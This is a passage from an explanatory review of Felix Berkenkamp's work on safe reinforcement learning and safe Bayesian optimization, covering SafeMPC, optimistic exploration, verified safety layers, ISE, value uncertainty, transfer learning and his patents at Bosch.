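They measured how much the controller learned on a simulated pendulum with safety plans of one to five steps. One-step plans soon yielded little new information, because the pendulum could barely leave the safe set. Four steps worked best in the 200 to 300 rounds they ran. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was so large that the controller became too cautious.

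In the second test, a simulated cart had to move from position −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3, without letting the pole it carried fall over. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes, or 48 runs. The new method, SafeMPC, used a two-step safety plan. The comparison method, Cautious MPC, used approximate safety constraints and had no plan for getting back to safety. The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal during the last episode, averaged over successful runs.

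| Steps planned for the task | Cautious MPC: failed runs | Cost | SafeMPC: failed runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 281.88 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164.26 | 0% | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153.16 | 0% | 163.42 |

With 15-step task plans, safety raised the cost by only about 7 percent, but with shorter plans the increase was much larger. The method had no failures in 48 runs, a strong result next to the comparison method, though the true failure rate could still be several percent. Koller and colleagues also designed the backup controllers from linear approximations of the true systems, whereas an engineer with a real machine would have to design one without knowing the true system.

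### Optimism, and why it conflicts with safety

Learning how a system moves in every state wastes data if the task involves only some of those states. Many algorithms instead choose the policy with the best expected reward under the current model, but this can stop them from exploring. Suppose a pendulum hangs down, and the algorithm is rewarded only when the pendulum is upright and penalized whenever it uses the motor. If the model's prediction of whether a swing will work is uncertain, doing nothing has the higher expected reward, so the algorithm never tries the swing or collects the data that would improve the prediction.

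Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, developed an optimistic method from partial results in Berkenkamp's thesis. It leaves out safety constraints altogether. The planner assumes that

next state = μ(x, a) + βσ(x, a)η

and chooses both the action a and the numbers η, each between −1 and 1. In effect, the planner pretends that the robot can steer its own luck within the model's error bounds. Curi and colleagues call η a "hallucinated" control. To ordinary planning software it looks like an extra motor, which makes a previously intractable problem practical. The robot carries out only a, and if the lucky outcome doesn't happen, the data correct the model.

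They also bound the regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. For episodes of N steps, the bound grows in proportion to

(L_σ β)ᴺ √(T N³ I)

where L_σ limits how fast the model's uncertainty changes and I measures how much uncertainty the data could still reveal. For Gaussian processes with some common kernels, the average loss per episode goes to zero. But the number of steps is an exponent. If L_σ β is 2, a 50-step episode multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵, so the theorem is reassuring about the long run and says little about how many episodes a real task would take.

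The experiments are more encouraging. Every method swung the pendulum up when there was no penalty for using the motor, but only the optimistic method did so at the highest penalty. It also learned faster on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks with smoother rewards, so it seems to help mainly when the reward gives little guidance.

Adding safety constraints to this method is harder than it looks, as Berkenkamp illustrates with two small examples in his thesis. In the first, the policy that appears to offer the most reward is unsafe, but no safe trial can establish this. Trying a similar, safe policy gives some information about the unsafe one, but less each time. A learner that keeps trying to reduce this uncertainty repeats the similar policy indefinitely and never tries the best safe policy.

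In the second example, the best policy is safe, but the learner can't yet prove it. It could do so by trying a poor policy, already known to be safe, just once. But another known safe policy earns more, so a learner that maximizes reward among proven policies always picks that one and learns nothing about the best policy.

Berkenkamp proposes planning optimistically, checking whether the plan is safe and, if it isn't, safely collecting data about it. This keeps the robot safe, but he has no proof that it finds a good policy. He and Turchetta could prove such a result for a finite number of states, because the learner at worst explores all of them. For continuous states and actions, he writes that safe exploration is "not yet fully understood".

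### Where the assumptions are weakest

Requiring a safe starting policy is reasonable for many machines, since an engineer's model is usually accurate near the resting point. The Lyapunov function is harder to supply. In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the predicted future cost, which falls at every step if each state away from rest has a positive cost. If the other assumptions hold, a poorly chosen Lyapunov function doesn't make the method unsafe, but it can make the algorithm reject many safe states, because the certified region has to be a level set of that function and its shape may fit the true safe region badly. Berkenkamp later worked with Spencer Richards on training neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions.

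The grid is the most obvious obstacle to using the 2017 method on a larger robot. At a hundred points per dimension, a pendulum with a two-dimensional state needs 10,000 points, and a system with six dimensions needs 10¹². The check can be slow because the policy doesn't need updating in real time, but checking 10¹² points isn't practical. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed. Koller and colleagues avoid the grid by using ellipsoids, but someone else has to provide a backup controller and a safe set.

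Safety also depends on the error bounds. Fiedler and colleagues' objection to SafeOpt applies here too, because B is unknown in practice and both of these safe-learning papers set β to 2. Model errors do particular damage once a planner uses the model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Berkenkamp's check is a sensible defense because it is based on an action's worst plausible outcome, but it works only if the error bounds are wide enough.

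### Verifying each action instead

An alternative approach leaves the learner unchanged and puts a verified safety layer between it and the machine. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three types of safety layer. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, action projection swaps it for the closest safe action, and action masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. All three need a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to still has a safe action available.

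Krasowski and colleagues tested all three with five learning algorithms in simulations of a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. None of the protected learners broke a safety constraint, while the unprotected ones still broke them after training. Action replacement performed best on average. Penalizing the learner each time the safety layer intervened improved the results further.

Krasowski and colleagues place the 2017 paper among methods with probabilistic guarantees, where an unsafe action may occasionally occur, and reserve the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees. The distinction is fair, but it can make the verified layer sound more certain than it is. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, including Schoellig, point out in their 2021 review *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. A hard guarantee fails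 if the real machine does something outside the verified model. The verified layer is the better choice when engineers can defend firm limits on every error and disturbance, especially as it works with almost any learner. Otherwise, Krasowski and colleagues themselves recommend probabilistic methods.

Koller and colleagues raise a different objection, that a safety layer that doesn't account for the task can trap the learner. In their example, a robot stands at 0 on a number line and may move one step left, one step right or stay. The left side is forbidden but offers a reward of 2, and position 1 offers a reward of 1. The learner keeps choosing to go left, the safety layer replaces that with the closest safe action, which is to stay, and the robot never moves. A penalty for each correction could teach the learner to go right instead, so the objection applies to safety layers that give the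 learner no feedback rather than to safety layers in general.

High dimensions are a problem for verified layers too. According to a survey by Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, a well-known way of computing safe sets, becomes infeasible beyond four state dimensions. Other ways of bounding the reachable states scale better, and the survey includes a verified layer that ran on a physical model race car. The 2017 and 2019 experiments were all simulations with at most four state dimensions.

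## Research at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence

Berkenkamp joined the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence after finishing his doctorate in 2019. His Bosch profile lists him as a research scientist but gives no start date. The center's page on reinforcement learning cites his 2020 paper with Curi and Krause, so he was probably there by then. The latest dated evidence of his job at Bosch is an archived copy of the profile from April 2024 and a paper from the same year that lists his affiliation as Bosch Corporate Research. He doesn't appear to have announced a move since. Bosch patents naming him as an inventor appeared until July 2025, but a patent can appear long after its inventor has left the company.

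On the profile, he says he wants to use uncertainty to learn from less data and to satisfy safety constraints while learning. His doctorate was mostly about safety, but much of his work at Bosch is about learning from less data. Only two of the main papers from these years prove that the trials stay safe. Alessandro Bottero led both, with Carlos Luis, Julia Vinogradska, Berkenkamp and Jan Peters. Luis led a series of papers on long-run reward by the same five. Vinogradska works at Bosch and Peters at the Technical University of Darmstadt, while Bottero and Luis had ties to both. According to TU Darmstadt's *Carlos Luis*, Luis began a doctorate there in April 2021 in collaboration with Bosch, after working on Amazon's delivery drones. Petru Tighineanu, another regular co-author, led work on reusing data from earlier tasks.

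### Choosing the most informative safe trial

SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose result is most uncertain. This is an indirect way to find new safe settings, because a very uncertain result may still reveal little about settings outside the set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks trials by how much they should reveal about whether other settings are safe.

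For any setting z, the Gaussian process gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy of this yes-or-no question measures how open it is:

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It peaks at ln 2, or about 0.69, when p is one half, and falls to zero when the answer is certain. The value of a trial at x is the expected drop in entropy at z:

I(x; z) = H(z) now − expected H(z) after a trial at x

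The algorithm, ISE, searches for the pair (x, z) with the largest I, where x must be in the safe set but z can be anywhere. It then runs the trial at x and updates the model.

The expected entropy has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace H with a bell-shaped curve that almost coincides with it:

H(z) ≈ ln 2 × exp(−(μ/σ)² / (π ln 2))

Here μ and σ are the predicted constraint value at z and its standard deviation. With this curve, the average over all possible results has a closed form. If the prediction at z lies exactly on the safety threshold, a trial at x removes the following share of the entropy:

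1 − √[(s² + σₓ²(1 − ρ²)) / (s² + σₓ²(1 − 0.08ρ²))]

where s is the measurement noise, σₓ is the uncertainty at x and ρ is the correlation between the constraint's values at x and z.

Suppose s is 0.2, candidate trial A has an uncertainty of 1 and a correlation of only 0.3 with z, and candidate trial B has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with z. If both count as expanders, SafeOpt selects A because its interval is wider. ISE selects B because B would remove 43 percent of the entropy at z, while A would remove only about 4 percent. If measurements at B were five times as noisy, B's share would drop to about 8 percent. SafeOpt's selection rule doesn't depend on the noise of the next measurement.

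ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid of settings. SafeOpt's grid makes it hard to use with more than about three settings. ISE can search a continuous range, but it must search for x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. For larger problems, Bottero and colleagues restrict each search to a random line through the space of settings.

ISE defines the safe set in the same way as the version of SafeOpt-MC that Berkenkamp tested in flight, so it has the same safety guarantee and relies on the same assumptions.

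The 2022 exploration theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. It guarantees that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it shrinks to zero, but it doesn't establish how much of the safe region ISE will find. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a finite list of settings, ISE eventually certifies the whole reachable region with high probability. To define this region, they start from the known safe setting, assume that the constraint is known there to within ε, add every setting that all valid models would then certify, and repeat.

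"Eventually" could be a very long time. The 2022 bound on the number of trials needed to reduce the model's variance to v includes a factor of roughly exp(0.46 M²/v), where M limits the size of the predicted constraint values. With M at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this factor is about 10²⁰. The 2024 bound has the same exponential form, while the bound for SafeOpt-MC grows only with 1/ε². The convergence proof also covers only finite lists, although a main attraction of ISE is that it works on continuous ranges.

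The 2024 paper adds a search for the best setting. For each safe trial, its algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates how much information the trial would give about the safety of other settings and how much it would give about the best value inside the safe set. ISE-BO then runs the trial for which the larger of these two amounts is highest. The comparison works best if performance and safety are on similar scales.

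### How much ISE gains, and how safe it was

In the first test, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 random functions of two settings from a Gaussian process and ran each method for 100 trials. ISE certified at least as much of the range as every version of StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that explores first and optimizes afterward. StageOpt's results depended heavily on its Lipschitz constant. But ISE did only about as well as the Lipschitz-free expander rule that Berkenkamp had already used on the drone.

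ISE had a clearer advantage in nine and ten dimensions, when measurements in one half of the range had ten times the noise variance of those in the other. It took the noise into account and certified safe settings far from the starting point, while the older methods stayed closer to it. In the 2024 results, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on 50 random problems and on a simulated rotary pendulum, but ISE-BO was better in four and six dimensions with uneven noise. The method seems most useful where noise varies or nobody can supply a good Lipschitz constant, and there is little evidence for switching to it for ordinary tuning of two settings.

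The safety figures are more worrying. Bottero and colleagues set β to 2 in all the 2022 experiments, the same value used in the quadrotor flights. On the random functions, which were constructed to fit the model, an average of at most 0.05 percent of trials were unsafe for every method. When they tuned three controller settings for a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 0.28 radians of upright, 5.5 percent of ISE's trials and 5.0 percent of StageOpt's were unsafe.

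That is about one unsafe trial in 18 for ISE, on a simple textbook system. Choosing more informative trials can't help if the confidence intervals are too narrow, so the result supports Fiedler and colleagues' objection to a fixed β.

### Uncertainty about long-run reward

ISE treats a whole run of the machine as one trial. In reinforcement learning, a robot must also estimate how a decision now will affect its reward many steps later. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected total reward from following a policy from that state, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. If many different models of the world fit the robot's data, each gives a different value. The variance of these values measures how much uncertainty about the model affects the robot's expected long-run reward.

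Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, calculate this variance with an uncertainty Bellman equation, which passes it back from later states to earlier ones:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² × (average U at the next state)

The average is over the policy's actions and the next states in the mean model. The term u(s) is the uncertainty that the current step adds. O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed an equation of this kind in 2018, and Zhou and colleagues tightened it in 2020, but both versions give only an upper bound on the variance.

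A two-round game gives the same numbers as Luis and colleagues' smallest example. A player passes the first round with probability 0.6 or 0.7, then wins 100 points with probability 0.4 or 0.5. The player doesn't know which probabilities apply, and all four combinations are equally likely. The expected winnings are therefore 24, 28, 30 or 35 points, and the variance of these four numbers is 15.7.

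Zhou's equation gives 21.31, which is 36 percent too high. After the first round, the expected winnings are 40 or 50 points, a variance of 25. Uncertainty about the first round adds 0.05² × 45², or 5.06. The equation multiplies the 25 by the average chance of passing the first round, 0.65, which gives 5.06 + 16.25 = 21.31. But the chance of passing scales the expected winnings, so their variance should be multiplied by the square of that chance. The average square is 0.425, which gives the correct total of 5.06 + 10.63 = 15.69.

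Luis and colleagues correct this by changing the local term:

u(s) = (variance of the next state's mean value, under the mean model) − (average variance of the next state's value within each possible model)

The second part is ordinary luck, which would remain even if the player knew all the probabilities. In the first round of the game, u is 460.69 − 461.25, or about −0.56. The added uncertainty has to be negative here for the total to be correct. If neither the policy nor the world involves chance, every probability is 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so the old equation is already exact.

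The difference matters for exploration. Luis and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes

average expected reward + λ√U

where λ sets how strongly the robot prefers uncertainty. If U also contains luck, the robot may keep going to places where results vary a lot but it has little left to learn.

The new equation is exact under two assumptions. First, the robot can't return to the same state within an episode, which engineers can arrange by counting the time step as part of the state. Second, the robot can't use what it learns about one state to predict how other states behave. The second assumption suits a table with a separate entry for each state, but it fails for models that generalize, such as the neural networks the team uses for robots. For these networks, the team trains another network to estimate U and replaces negative local terms with zero. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that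 they have no formal proof for this version.

### Tests of the new equation

DeepSea is a grid in which the learner moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner, so the learner must accept repeated penalties before reaching it. On a grid of 30 by 30, a learner that moved at random would find the reward about once in a billion episodes. Luis and colleagues ran each method five times, for 1,000 episodes each time. Their equation led to less regret at every grid size they tested than the older equation or sampling a single model per episode.

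They then used a world of seven rooms where the learner could revisit states, which violates the first assumption. Small rewards near the start and in the leftmost room distracted the learner from a large one in the rightmost room. The new equation again gave the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes.

The results on simulated robots are more modest. On the pendulum task from Berkenkamp's earlier work with Curi on optimism, the new equation performed better than Zhou's at all three noise levels, while a standard method without a model soon learned to do nothing. But averaging over several models, with no bonus for uncertainty, also did well. The new equation somewhat improved performance on three walking and running tasks. Luis and colleagues write that they "cannot make broad claims" from these experiments, which seems right, since support for the theory comes from the grid results and the robot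 results mainly show that the approximation is usable.

In a follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), Luis, Bottero and colleagues introduce QU-SAC, an algorithm that uses a simpler approximation of U. One number determines whether it seeks or avoids uncertainty. Seeking uncertainty helps a robot that can explore, while avoiding it helps a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded data and can't test whether a promising plan works. The researchers report better results in both situations than with other estimates of uncertainty.

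In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) estimate the whole distribution of possible values, not just its variance, using evenly spaced quantiles. These quantiles can show that one policy has a small chance of a terrible result and another does not, even when both have the same variance. An engineer could then, for example, choose a policy by its average over the worst cases.

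None of these three papers gives a safety guarantee. A policy that avoids uncertainty may well cause fewer accidents, but nothing in the method limits how often it breaks a constraint. The method also depends on a large enough estimate of uncertainty. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, cite Luis's equation and list underestimation by neural networks among the open problems of this approach. They train one network to reproduce a fixed random network from the robot's data and take the remaining error as the uncertainty, which avoids using a separate equation to pass uncertainty from state to state. In their tests, this worked about as well as a large group of networks and needed much less computation.

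### Reusing data from earlier tasks

Another way to save trials is to start with data from similar machines. *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which Tighineanu, Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote, compares ways of building a model of a new task on top of models of old ones. *Scalable Meta-Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024), by a largely overlapping team, introduces ScaML-GP for cases with many old tasks. It treats the new function as a weighted sum of the old functions plus a correction:

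new function = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + correction

Before the first trial on the new task, ScaML-GP's prediction is the weighted sum of the old models' predictions. Their remaining uncertainty carries over, so a poorly measured old task can't make the new model overconfident. ScaML-GP fits each old task separately. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so for 20 tasks with 100 measurements each, one joint fit would take about 400 times as much computation as separate fits.

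MALIBO, also from 2024, directly predicts how worthwhile a trial would be instead of modeling performance. This makes it less sensitive to old tasks with different scales or kinds of noise. It includes a second model for new tasks that are unlike the old ones.

All three papers are about efficiency and give no safety guarantee. Old data could in principle help to certify new settings, as in the drone flights at increasing speeds, but a misleading old task would then cause unsafe trials, not just wasted ones. Other researchers, without Berkenkamp, have continued the work on efficiency with SMOG, a method from January 2026 that extends ScaML-GP.

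### Patents and conference work

Patent Leaderboard's *Felix Berkenkamp*, a page of compiled patent data, lists four US patents for Bosch that name him as an inventor. The one closest to a familiar product covers "optimum parameterization of a driving dynamics control system for vehicles", which means choosing the best settings for the system that controls how a vehicle handles. It came out on September 10, 2024, according to TREA's *Felix Berkenkamp*, another patent listing.

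The other three patents followed in 2025. The January patent covers controlling a physical system, and the March patent covers improving how robots learn a policy. The July patent, on controlling a physical or chemical process, lists the same six people as the 2022 transfer learning paper, so it may well protect related work.

These records show what Bosch wanted to protect, but they don't establish that any vehicle, robot or factory uses it. Bosch's reinforcement learning page describes applying the group's research to real systems in the company, but that doesn't show that Bosch uses these four inventions.

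Berkenkamp was also one of the editors of the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field, and was the conference's publications chair in 2025.
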